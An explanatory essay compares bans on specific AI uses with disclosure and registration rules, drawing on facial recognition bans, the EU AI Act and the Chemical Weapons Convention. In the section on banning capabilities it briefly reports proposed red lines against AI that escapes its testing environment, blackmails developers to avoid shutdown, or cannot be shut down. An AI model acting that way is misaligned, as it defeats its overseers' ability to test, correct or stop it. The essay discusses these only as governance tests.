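# Banning Specific Uses of AI or Requiring Disclosure: How the Two Strategies Hold Up

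## Two kinds of rule and the three cases used to test them

Governments that want to limit what people do with artificial intelligence mostly use one of two kinds of rule. A use-specific ban forbids a named use of a technology but leaves the technology itself legal. For example, a city can forbid its police to use facial recognition while local stores can still buy and use the software. A disclosure regime allows the use but requires someone to give information about it to the public, the people affected or a regulator. Legislators in the United States and Europe have tried both, sometimes in the same statute, and the two have different weaknesses.

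### Who has to do what

San Francisco's surveillance ordinance contains both a ban and a disclosure requirement. The ban, in a city code that the Board of Supervisors amended in 2019 and voters amended again in 2024, makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition on city devices or software. The disclosure requirement applies to a department that ends up possessing the technology anyway, such as on a phone that unlocks by face. The department must certify each year that it is following the rules and post the certificate on its website.

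A ban makes conduct unlawful, so anyone who wants to avoid a fine or a lawsuit stops. It doesn't require outsiders to read or understand anything, but someone must be able to notice a breach, and the penalty must be worth avoiding. San Francisco's ban binds only the user, while the prohibitions in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, cover both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. The Act's heaviest fines run to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025).

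Disclosure rules have to work through more steps than bans before they reduce harm. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of the datasets they used. For a summary to protect anyone, it has to be true and contain what readers need, readers have to be able to put pressure on the developer by leaving, suing or complaining to an official, and the developer then has to change something. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in this process: a specification gap between a law's goals and the facts it demands, an enforcement gap between the duty to disclose and any check that the facts are right, and an outcome gap between publishing information and behaving differently. The enforcement gap is wide for AI because so much of the material is self-declaration, which is information that a regulated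 party supplies about itself and nobody else has checked. The paper points out that querying a finished model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data.

Who receives the information also matters. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, compared several US bills and found that all required some disclosure, most commonly to the technology's users or customers. Some also required disclosure to the public, and one, the SANDBOX Act, also required it to the federal government. A customer who dislikes what she reads can go elsewhere, but someone whose face a police camera has just scanned can't, so a notice to her does little unless it also reaches a person with power over the police.

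### From no rule to a ban on the technology

Both strategies belong on a longer scale of severity, which starts with no rule. An AI system that fits none of the AI Act's risk categories, such as a spam filter, stays "mostly unregulated", according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). The one remaining general duty concerns the AI literacy of the staff who work with it. The next step is disclosure alone, such as California's dataset summaries.

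Registration is a form of disclosure in which somebody must enter the system or its operator in an official database. The AI Act applies this duty to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, which it allows subject to testing, documentation and registration. Under the European Commission's *Article 49* text, a provider must register itself and most such systems before marketing them, and a public authority must register its use. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for this class of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

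A permission rule forbids a use unless the user meets stated conditions, such as a court order or a council vote. San Francisco has one for surveillance technology in general, including licence-plate readers. A department must submit an impact report, a city committee must draft a policy and consider it at a public hearing, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, must approve the policy by ordinance. Since Proposition E, a 2024 ballot measure, the police can start using a new tool at once, provided they submit a policy within a year, and can keep using it unless the Board votes the policy down. For the police, the rule now looks more like a disclosure requirement with a Board veto.

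Use-specific bans, such as the EU's prohibition of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, rank above permission rules. A ban on the technology itself ranks highest and would forbid anyone to build or hold the capability, whatever they meant to do with it. The EU came close to this in 2026, when it acted against "nudification" apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, but it deliberately stopped short. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. A technology ban would have outlawed the image generators, including their lawful uses.

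The scale measures how much a rule forbids, which is separate from what the rule targets. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, sorts them by whether they target applications or technology. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 targeted technology, covering any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing, but it mostly required developers to test and report. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. A rule that covers a whole technology can therefore be milder than an outright ban on one narrow use.

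### Five ways to say what a rule covers

Every rule on the scale has to mark off the things it applies to. Legislators have five main ways of doing this.

- By named item: the rule covers whatever is on a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of chemicals, and Schedule 1 lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. (The OPCW is the organisation that carries out the treaty.)
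- By technique: the rule covers a way of doing something. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* defines face recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person from the face.
- By purpose: the rule covers anything made or used for a forbidden end. The same chemical weapons treaty reaches any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.
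- By effect: the rule looks at what happens, whatever anyone intended. The AI Act's clause on manipulation covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, in the copy of the text that INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces.
- By numerical threshold: the rule applies above a set quantity. Executive Order 14110 set its main reporting line at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training.

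A list-based definition is easy to follow but easily becomes outdated. A purpose-based definition lasts longer, but enforcers have to prove what somebody intended. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) attributes the popularity of thresholds to how easily they pick out potentially dangerous systems in advance, "albeit imperfectly". Defining "AI" and regulating that seems to work worst. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) tested candidate definitions against the requirements of good legal drafting and concluded that definitions based on particular techniques, applications or capabilities all did better than the general term, although a long list of techniques would probably cover too much.

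A definition can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that laws on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) often regulate a system's apparent "reasoning". These laws therefore cover any product whose maker describes it in those terms, but miss the engineering decisions that create the risk, such as which tools and data the agent can reach.

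### Why any such rule comes under strain

Definitional evasion means continuing the conduct a rule was aimed at in a form its wording does not cover. Yew and his co-authors call this "avoision", behaviour between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a law but defeats its intent. Their examples come from well outside computing. They write that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get plants with similar qualities that were not technically "genetically modified". Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

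The cheapest way to get around the AI Act may be to add a person. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a firm could have an employee nominally approve each output and argue that the system only gives advice. Yew and colleagues reply that people tend to over-rely on such advice, so the harm may be no smaller. Firms have a reason to obey only the letter of the law, because compliance can cost an estimated €400,000 for some systems and open defiance risks the fines mentioned above. The paper's AI examples are mostly forecasts, since in 2025 Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act. A company that redesigns its product so that the harm disappears has complied rather than engaged in avoision, even if its lawyers would describe both in the same words.

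Disclosure rules have this problem too. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines exclude linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, from the definition of an AI system but can include rule-based expert systems. A public body could therefore use a regression to score benefit claimants without having to list it in a register that covers only AI.

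Capability diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors as it becomes cheaper, easier to copy or openly available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites GPT-3, a language model. Training it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the process into two effects. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor can do more than before, so the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead.

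The access effect makes a rule harder to enforce. An enforcer who once had to watch a few companies has to watch hundreds, and eventually perhaps individuals at home. A fixed computing threshold also becomes less effective if the same performance takes less computing each year, because a model as capable as last year's can fall below it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that controls on computing may influence when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than whether it becomes available. The performance effect is better for disclosure. If large developers reach new capabilities first, requiring them to report what they find gives everyone else some warning.

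### Three cases

The city bans concern facial recognition, software that turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates in a database. The software reports a match when the similarity passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones. Live facial recognition checks faces in a video feed against a watchlist as people pass. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for a face from a stored photograph or recording, typically to identify a suspect.

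In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own government from using facial recognition, by a vote of 8 to 1, as Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019) reported. Other cities followed. These bans have been in force for years and bind a small set of public bodies that keep records, so they offer useful evidence on whether an agency stops using a technology when its own city bans it. They are a poor guide to private conduct. San Francisco's measure, for example, does not cover federal agencies, companies or private citizens, as Smart Cities Dive noted at the time.

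The EU prohibitions are the broadest set of use-specific bans that any legislature has written for AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine forbidden practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and legislators set the ninth, on nudification and child sexual abuse material, to take effect from 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The prohibitions are good evidence on drafting, since they bind companies as well as governments and lawyers have examined every clause, but they offer very little evidence on results so far. A year after the first eight took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant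 to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) recorded national governments' view that there was too little experience to judge the bans' effectiveness. The Forum dates the start of enforceability to August 2025, while the Commission dates it to August 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful case from outside AI because it has been in force since 1997, long enough for substances to appear that its drafters did not list. It also governs materials that industry needs for peaceful purposes, and AI poses the same difficulty. The treaty can therefore show how well a definition based on purpose holds up over time. The comparison is weaker on verification, because chemicals are physical goods kept in plants that inspectors can visit, while anyone can copy a trained model like any other file. The treaty also differs in binding only states, of which there are fewer than two hundred.

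### Where the two strategies part

The most basic difference between the two kinds of rule is what conduct counts as success. A ban succeeds if the named use stops, though this is sometimes hard to observe because a department that breaks the rule has every reason to keep quiet. For a disclosure rule to succeed, it isn't enough that people file the forms. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, examines whether registers make accountability possible or "merely institutionalize its appearance", and any disclosure law has to answer roughly the same doubt.

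Another consideration is whether a regulated party can avoid the rule by exploiting its definitions. Both strategies are vulnerable to this, but evading a ban lets the party keep the forbidden use, while evading a disclosure duty saves it only some paperwork and possibly some embarrassment. Regulated parties would therefore probably work harder to find loopholes in bans.

As AI tools become cheaper and more widespread, the two kinds of rule become harder to enforce for different reasons. A ban on a specific use still applies, but there are more people to catch. A disclosure rule needs an identifiable person to file a report, and someone running a downloaded model at home is unlikely to file one.

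It is also unclear whether bans and disclosure rules compete with or complement each other. They compete when a legislature passes a disclosure law because it lacks the votes for a ban or wants to appear to be acting. But the bans described above already rely on disclosure. A San Francisco department that receives a face recognition result it did not ask for stays within the law only if it logs the receipt in its annual surveillance report, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare which riot control agents they hold. Disclosure may also depend on bans, since a citizen who learns from a register that an agency is doing something outrageous still needs a law that forbids it.

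## The case for prohibiting particular uses

The fullest case for banning a use of AI comes from the dispute over facial recognition. Much of it is the work of two American professors, the law scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger, who called the technology "a menace disguised as a gift" in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018). They and their allies make five arguments. Some show only that notices are not enough, and requiring a court order would address the concerns behind those about as well as a ban.

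### Harm without error

Public criticism of facial recognition usually starts with its mistakes. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for more than a day over a robbery he had not committed. But this criticism weakens as the software improves. Selinger and Hartzog (2020) argue in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* that even an error-free system would do harm, perhaps more of it, because officials would want to use it more often. People who expect the police to identify them at a protest or a place of worship will sometimes stay away, even if no officer ever abuses the system. Neither testing nor disclosure can remove that harm, and a sign announcing that the cameras recognise faces might well keep more people at home.

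Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, goes further and places the harm in the technology itself, because it turns faces into numbers. Drawing on scholars of race such as Simone Browne, Stark argues that institutions have long created racial categories by measuring and ranking bodies, so facial recognition would push even a society without racism towards it. Plutonium is toxic because of its structure, whoever handles it, and has only a few specialised uses, such as powering space probes. Using facial recognition to confirm people's identities online is, for Stark, like heating houses with plutonium, since other methods do the job with far less risk.

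Opponents reply that a ban this broad gives up too many benefits. The *Law Review* article *Law Enforcement’s Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras* quotes the view that it is "too blunt" to write such tools off because of a risk of misuse. It also notes that the US Department of Justice values instant identification and the money that agencies save on staff to review video. Stark responds by asking whether something less dangerous would work. That is persuasive for unlocking a phone, where a passcode will do, but less so for finding a missing child in hours of footage.

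Stark also concedes more than the plutonium comparison suggests. Stark would ban facial recognition for "almost all practical purposes" but leaves room for a tightly regulated tool to help people with impaired sight. If turning a face into numbers were always wrong, that tool would be wrong too. So the argument must be that the harm outweighs the benefit in nearly every use, which someone has to judge use by use. That argument supports a long list of banned uses better than it supports a ban on the technology.

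### Getting used to it

Another argument for prohibition is that people can get used to a practice that a government allows on condition of disclosure. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes how this weakens privacy law, which relies on social norms to decide which intrusions count as violations. Each new camera on a doorbell or a pair of glasses takes away too little privacy for a court to care about, but people come to expect less privacy, and the next intrusion then has a lower standard to meet. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, applies this argument to harmless and even helpful uses of facial recognition and concludes that only prohibition can stop the decline. Stark makes a similar complaint about Apple's animoji, cartoon faces that copy the user's expressions, and calls such features "facial privacy loss leaders".

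A disclosure rule does not interrupt this process and may speed it up, because a practice with a form, a register entry and a sign on the wall looks as if somebody has approved it.

Systems also become harder to remove once agencies depend on them. American police already had mugshots and driver's licence photos to use as a face database, and the company Clearview AI had scraped three billion faces from the internet. Georgetown University researchers cited by Selinger and Hartzog found that at least one in four state or local police departments could run face searches through their own or another agency's system. Prohibitionists conclude that bans should come early. San Francisco banned the technology when its police were not using it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco’s ban on face recognition is only the start*.

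The obvious objection is that this is a slippery-slope argument, and accepting one use doesn't always lead people to accept the next. Many people who have chosen to unlock their phones with their faces may still object to the police scanning a crowd. Another objection is that it is too late for a ban. Selinger and Hartzog answer the second objection by listing what had happened by August 2020: thirteen cities had banned government use, IBM had left the business, Amazon had stopped selling the software to police for a year, and Microsoft was refusing to sell to them until there was a national law. It's a good answer, but if cities and companies could turn back after years of growing use, normalisation is not as close to inevitable as Hartzog suggests.

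### People who cannot refuse

Privacy rules often rely on notice and choice, which works only if people can go elsewhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, points out that people can't leave their faces at home or replace them like stolen passwords. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog (2019) argue that consent also fails because the risks are too obscure for individuals to judge, and because even well-informed individual decisions don't protect people's shared interest in being able to move around unrecognised.

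Ban the Scan's *Your face is not a serial number* recounts how Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, used facial recognition to turn lawyers away at the door. Ban the Scan, a coalition of 27 organisations, wants New York City and New York State to prohibit such systems. With a notice at the entrance, those lawyers would have known about the facial recognition but still been turned away.

Disclosure can work through other people, though. Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a New York apartment building, were able to fight their landlord's plan to replace key fobs with face recognition because they knew about it. Voters and reporters can act on information too. The EFF replies that it can be exceedingly difficult to find out whose faces an agency has scanned, so the people with the strongest complaint may never learn that they were scanned.

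This argument defeats a rule that relies on individual consent, but it doesn't establish the need for a ban. Wiretap rules require a judge's permission, not the suspect's, and Selinger and Hartzog themselves ask why the United States has no comparable federal rules for facial recognition. Anyone who wants a ban has to explain why a judge or a council shouldn't decide case by case.

### Why not decide case by case

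Case-by-case rules require someone to weigh benefits against harms, and the agency that wants the tool usually knows most about both. If refused, the agency can try again with a better product or a more sympathetic case. In 2019 the data ethicist Laura Noren told MIT Technology Review that companies would lobby for an accuracy threshold that would make a system legal if its makers could show that it made few mistakes. Under such a rule, every improvement in the software reopens the question of whether to allow it, while a ban stands until the legislature votes again.

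San Francisco offers a small piece of evidence that bans are harder to bargain away, as prohibitionists would expect. In 2024 its voters loosened the approval rule for new police surveillance tools, while the face recognition ban in the same code remained. One city's vote can't prove the general claim.

A ban should also be easier to enforce, because a court only has to find that the use took place. The EFF recommends letting any resident sue, as Oakland does, without proving that the software scanned her own face. Under a balancing test, she would also have to argue that the use was unjustified, probably without seeing the agency's reasons for it.

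The drawback of a total ban is that it forbids the use even when nearly everyone would welcome it, such as in a kidnapping investigation. Prohibitionists who refuse an emergency exception argue that people who see the technology used in emergencies will soon accept it for routine work. This is the normalisation argument discussed earlier, and it is no stronger when applied to emergencies.

In practice the bans have exceptions. The EFF compared 17 local bans and found five kinds:

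- Some cities let staff use software that finds faces in order to blur them before releasing police video.
- Some let employees unlock work phones with their faces.
- Some allow face locks on restricted buildings.
- A few let police investigating a specific crime use a match that another organisation obtained. The EFF opposes this, and 12 of the 17 bans don't allow it.
- A few exempt compliance with a federal law on missing children. The EFF calls this unnecessary, because that law only requires agencies to report information they already hold.

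The line between permitted and prohibited uses is less clear than campaigners suggest, but checking a use against a short list of permitted ones is still easier than judging whether it is proportionate. King County, for example, allows face-finding software only to protect the privacy of people in a recording before its release, and forbids staff to keep any facial recognition data from the process.

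### Stigma, and actors outside the ban

Enforcement is never complete, but the last of the five arguments is that a ban can work without it. In *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*, Hartzog writes that facial recognition deserves to be "completely rejected, banned, and stigmatized". The idea is that people avoid what others regard as shameful even when nobody is checking. The standard example is the taboo on chemical weapons. A ban marks a practice as shameful to officials and companies, whereas a disclosure rule implies that it is acceptable if they fill in the form.

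Facial recognition bans have spread from city to city. By the EFF's count, at least 16 municipalities followed San Francisco within three years, and the Ban the Scan campaign now cites the bans in Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis as a reason for New York to be next. This is evidence that legislators copy one another, but it is much weaker evidence that police officers feel bound by the bans. Evidence for that would have to come from how officers behaved after the bans passed.

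The hardest objection to this argument is that a banned use can move to people the ban doesn't cover. San Francisco's facial recognition ban left companies free to use the same software, and police who are barred from running a search can ask another agency to run it. The usual reply is to widen the ban. Berkeley forbids city staff to use facial recognition information from any source, and the Ban the Scan campaign backs four New York State bills that would cover police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public. But a wider ban has more opponents. MIT Technology Review judged a full private-sector ban unlikely because so many consumers already liked the products.

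The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* tried to solve displacement by appealing to every government at once. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that implements the chemical weapons treaty. They asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" already working by then. The Call endorses no particular red line but offers examples, including bans on social scoring and on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Another would ban AI systems from passing as human without disclosing that they are AI, so developers could comply with it through disclosure.

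Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Even the campaign's plan for the end of 2026 was more modest than its headline demand, calling for either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing states to launch them. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was also calling for red lines in September 2026 and asking "where is the action?" That month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), however, found movement elsewhere, in coalitions of like-minded states and a narrow deal between the United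 States and China on AI incidents.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be well past the Call's deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which is closer to disclosure than to prohibition. He does want a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he was still urging states to begin negotiating one.

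The campaign argues that if the great powers are reluctant, others can start without them. It cites the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons, both of which smaller states and civil society groups produced while the largest military powers stayed out. These precedents show that a norm can begin without the major powers, but they are less reassuring about AI, because the United States and China build the strongest models and their restraint matters most.

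### Banning a capability

Some of the Call's examples go beyond uses. It suggests banning the development of any system that people could not shut down after losing control of it, whatever its purpose. In an open letter of October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked for a similar ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The institute's ban would last until the technology was "reliably safe and controllable" and had public support, according to the Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), so it is, strictly speaking, a permission rule for a capability.

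The point about refusal applies best to capabilities, since nobody can opt out of an epidemic caused by a pathogen that a stranger designed with an AI system's help. The worry about entrenchment also applies, and may be stronger, because a developer can't recall model files that thousands of people have copied, whereas a city can cancel a camera contract.

The claim that a use is harmful even when well run applies better to some capabilities than to others. It applies to a system that might escape the control of careful, well-meaning operators, but poorly to an image generator, because most of the harm depends on what people choose to make. Banning a capability would also forbid all its harmless uses, which strengthens the objection about lost benefits. Stigma is also harder to attach to a tool that many people use for ordinary work.

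Of the arguments for banning particular uses, the one about bright lines applies least well to banning capabilities. Whether an agency searched a face database is a question of fact, but capabilities come in degrees, and developers often discover them only after training a model. Türk proposed that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. An inspector could apply that test only after someone had built the system, and only if the developer let her in or reported what had happened. The Call accepts that enforcement would depend on such access or reporting, and proposes an international body, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, to audit AI systems and verify that they comply.

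## The case for disclosure and registration

A legislature that bans a use of AI has to know in advance which use deserves a ban, and people who prefer disclosure doubt that legislatures often know this. They also argue that a disclosure rule can cover uses nobody foresaw, lets beneficial uses continue, is easier to pass, and gives buyers, courts, journalists and voters information they can act on. The strength of these arguments depends largely on who receives the information.

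### Acting before the facts are in

In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their routines around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that the slowness of legislatures, which legal scholars call the pacing problem, makes the dilemma worse.

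A legislature can require disclosure before it knows which uses of AI are harmful, and decide later what to ban. Companies may also learn from their own reports. When US law made manufacturers report the toxic chemicals they released, companies had to set up systems to measure their pollution, often for the first time. Fung, Graham and Weil recount in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that some chief executives said having to sign the reports made them focus on the total released. An AI developer may know much more than outsiders do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a company could greatly improve its leading models in-house without anyone outside knowing, and recommends that governments require companies to disclose their current capabilities.

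But disclosure deals with only half of the dilemma. It supplies knowledge, but while the reports come in, police forces sign contracts and firms reorganise around the software, which makes its use harder to change. Prohibitionists can therefore fairly cite Collingridge too. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome and favoured governance that adapts to new evidence, but a disclosure law fits that advice only if somebody intends to act on the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a concrete plan for basing later decisions on what companies disclose.

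*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more pessimistic about what legislators can know. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, it argues that the knowledge needed to write a good law is scattered among many people, and much of it is tacit, so no central body could collect it. That counts against bans, but also against disclosure forms, because someone has to choose the questions and a company can report only what it can put into words. The best reason to begin with disclosure is probably that a badly chosen question only wastes some paperwork, while a badly chosen ban can deprive people of a useful product.

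### The technique and the practice

Bans on AI often name a technique, as San Francisco's ban on face recognition does. In *We're Banning Facial Recognition. We're Missing the Point*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2020) objected that surveillance doesn't depend on any one technique. It has three parts: identifying people, correlating what they do at different times and places, and discriminating, or treating them differently as a result. Face recognition is only one way to identify people. Cameras and lasers can pick them out by their gait or heartbeat, and phones broadcast a unique number called a MAC address. Schneier argues that if a store switches from tracking shoppers' faces to tracking their phones, the ban has made no difference. The store doesn't even need their names, as long as it can recognise the same person again.

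A disclosure law can cover a practice regardless of the technique used. A 2018 Vermont law requires data brokers, the companies that collect and sell information about people, to register and explain in broad terms what kind of data they collect. It applies whether the data came from a camera or a credit card. Similarly, a city that requires its departments to report every surveillance tool will learn about tools invented after it wrote the rule.

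Schneier's argument supports broad rules more than it supports disclosure, though. He calls for rules on when anyone may identify people without their consent, how companies may combine and sell data, and when they may discriminate, and some of those rules would surely be prohibitions. A disclosure law that named only facial recognition would miss phone tracking, just as a ban on facial recognition would. The advantage of disclosure is that legislators can make it broad without outlawing useful systems. Having to register every system that tracks people would be a nuisance, but a ban on all of them would outlaw the cameras on toll roads.

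### What a ban would give up

Police and others who oppose bans mostly point to what they would lose. RealClearPolicy's *Facial Recognition Bans Handcuff Law Enforcement* (2019) points out that without the software, officers identify witnesses and suspects by searching through mug shots or asking the public, which is slow and often inaccurate. Faster searches would let them investigate small crimes they now tend to ignore, such as car break-ins. Police in Fort Worth, Texas, were using the software to look for missing children online. *Banning Facial Recognition Is Not the Answer*, in the International Association of Chiefs of Police's *Police Chief Magazine*, adds that the technology could bring better security and quicker screening at airports.

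*Facial Recognition as a Less-Bad Option* (Bambauer 2021) compares the software with what the police would do without it and concludes that the software's risks are smaller. This is the right comparison, and an argument that rests only on the software's faults leaves it out. The think tank CSIS likens unregulated facial recognition to driving without traffic rules. The main example in its *Regulating Facial Recognition Technology* is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. CSIS argues that many of those involved would have escaped punishment without the technology. That is hard to check because nobody knows how many of them investigators would have found by other means.

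Hardly any of this is an argument for disclosure alone. CSIS wants strict controls on police use and Bambauer wants "sensible limits", so both are closer to a permission rule. Companies have sometimes taken a similar line. Microsoft, for example, refused to sell facial recognition to the police until a national law regulated it. Disclosure can add a check on the claimed benefits. If a department had to publish how many searches it ran, how many produced a lead and how many pointed to the wrong person, both sides could argue from those figures instead of anecdotes.

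### Easy to pass

Disclosure laws are popular with legislators. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made American lenders state the cost of credit, passed the Senate 92 to 0. The federal government adopted 133 similar policies from 1996 to 2005, according to a count in *Full Disclosure* reported by The American Prospect. AI law has followed the same pattern. In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) read 129 enacted and proposed measures, nine-tenths of them American, and found that legislators treated transparency as a central way to reduce harm.

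Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, explain the appeal of disclosure. It costs the government almost nothing, seems to require only a little more communication, and does not restrict prices or products. Companies rarely fight it hard, because they prefer it to harsher rules. Supporters also expect firms to obey more readily, since a firm that complies can keep its product. The California report adds that AI companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

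The costs of disclosure can be larger than they look, however. *Full Disclosure* says they are often very significant, and notes that companies that can't stop a disclosure law fight over what it covers. Disclosure laws also have to be enforced. For years the US Department of Labor checked only a small percentage of trade unions' financial reports, and many of the reports were late or incomplete. Whether companies obey AI disclosure laws is an empirical question, but the theory gives no reason to expect that they will without inspections and fines.

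Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two American law professors, see the political ease of passing disclosure laws as a point against them. Lawmakers can show that they have acted while someone else pays, so they seldom ask whether the information will help anyone. A bill that passes by 92 votes to none may not require very much.

### From publication to changed conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil describe the process by which a published fact changes practice as an "action cycle" of four steps, each of which can fail.

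1. The discloser publishes the information. It has to be accurate and in a standard form, so that people can compare one organisation with another, and someone has to penalise those who stay silent or lie.
2. Users take it in. They need to see it when and where they make the decision, to understand it, and to care about what it tells them.
3. Users change their choices. For this they need a real alternative, or some way to complain that counts.
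4. The discloser responds. Its managers have to notice what users did, work out why, and have both a reason to care and the means to improve.

The book's best example is restaurant hygiene grades. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display in their windows the A, B or C from their latest inspection. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat, and restaurants quickly notice when they lose customers. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens got cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Of eight American disclosure systems they examined, Fung, Graham and Weil rated only two, the restaurant grades and corporate financial reports, as firmly part of how both users and disclosers make decisions.

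Hiring software is a harder case for disclosure. Suppose a city requires every employer that ranks job applicants with software to post a yearly bias audit on its website, comparing how often the software passes people from different groups. If it passes 50% of the men and 39% of the women, the ratio is 0.78. That ratio is only as reliable as the employer's records, and comparing it with another employer's is of little use if the two define a "pass" differently. To act on the ratio, an applicant has to find it before she applies, know whether 0.78 is bad, and have another job to apply for. The employer then has to notice that she stayed away, but its files contain no record of people who never applied.

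Applicants are therefore unlikely to drive the cycle. Workers were in a similar position when US regulations made employers post data sheets on hazardous chemicals. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and many of those who did understand the danger felt unable to change jobs or persuade their managers to use other chemicals. The information had more influence on manufacturers choosing suppliers.

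That suggests others could make better use of the audits. An employer buying hiring software could compare the results of rival products, and a civil rights group could collect hundreds of audits and sue over the worst. American mortgage data work roughly this way. Few borrowers look at them before choosing a lender, but community groups use them to challenge bank mergers, since merging banks must satisfy regulators about their lending in poorer areas. Some disclosers also improve because they expect a reaction, so an employer might fix its software the week before the audit.

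Disclosure may change conduct without serving its purpose. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call a policy effective only if the changes it produces advance its aims. Reporting led manufacturers to cut their toxic releases overall, but some may have switched to more toxic chemicals that they did not have to report. An employer embarrassed by its audit could likewise drop the software and go back to managers whose biases nobody measures.

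### Telling the people affected

The best-known attack on disclosure concerns notices to individuals. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a notice works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them well, and people read, understand and use them, and that this almost never happens. More information doesn't help, because people can absorb only so much. The warnings that American police read to suspects average 96 words, while one estimate is that people can take in fewer than 75. Legislators also consider each notice separately, although people face all of them at once, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed", and can do more harm than good.

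Disclosure can weaken a person's legal position. An American court may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term that the company hid, but a customer who signed a form disclosing the term can't claim it was hidden. A job applicant who clicks "I understand that software will assess my application" might weaken her position in a similar way.

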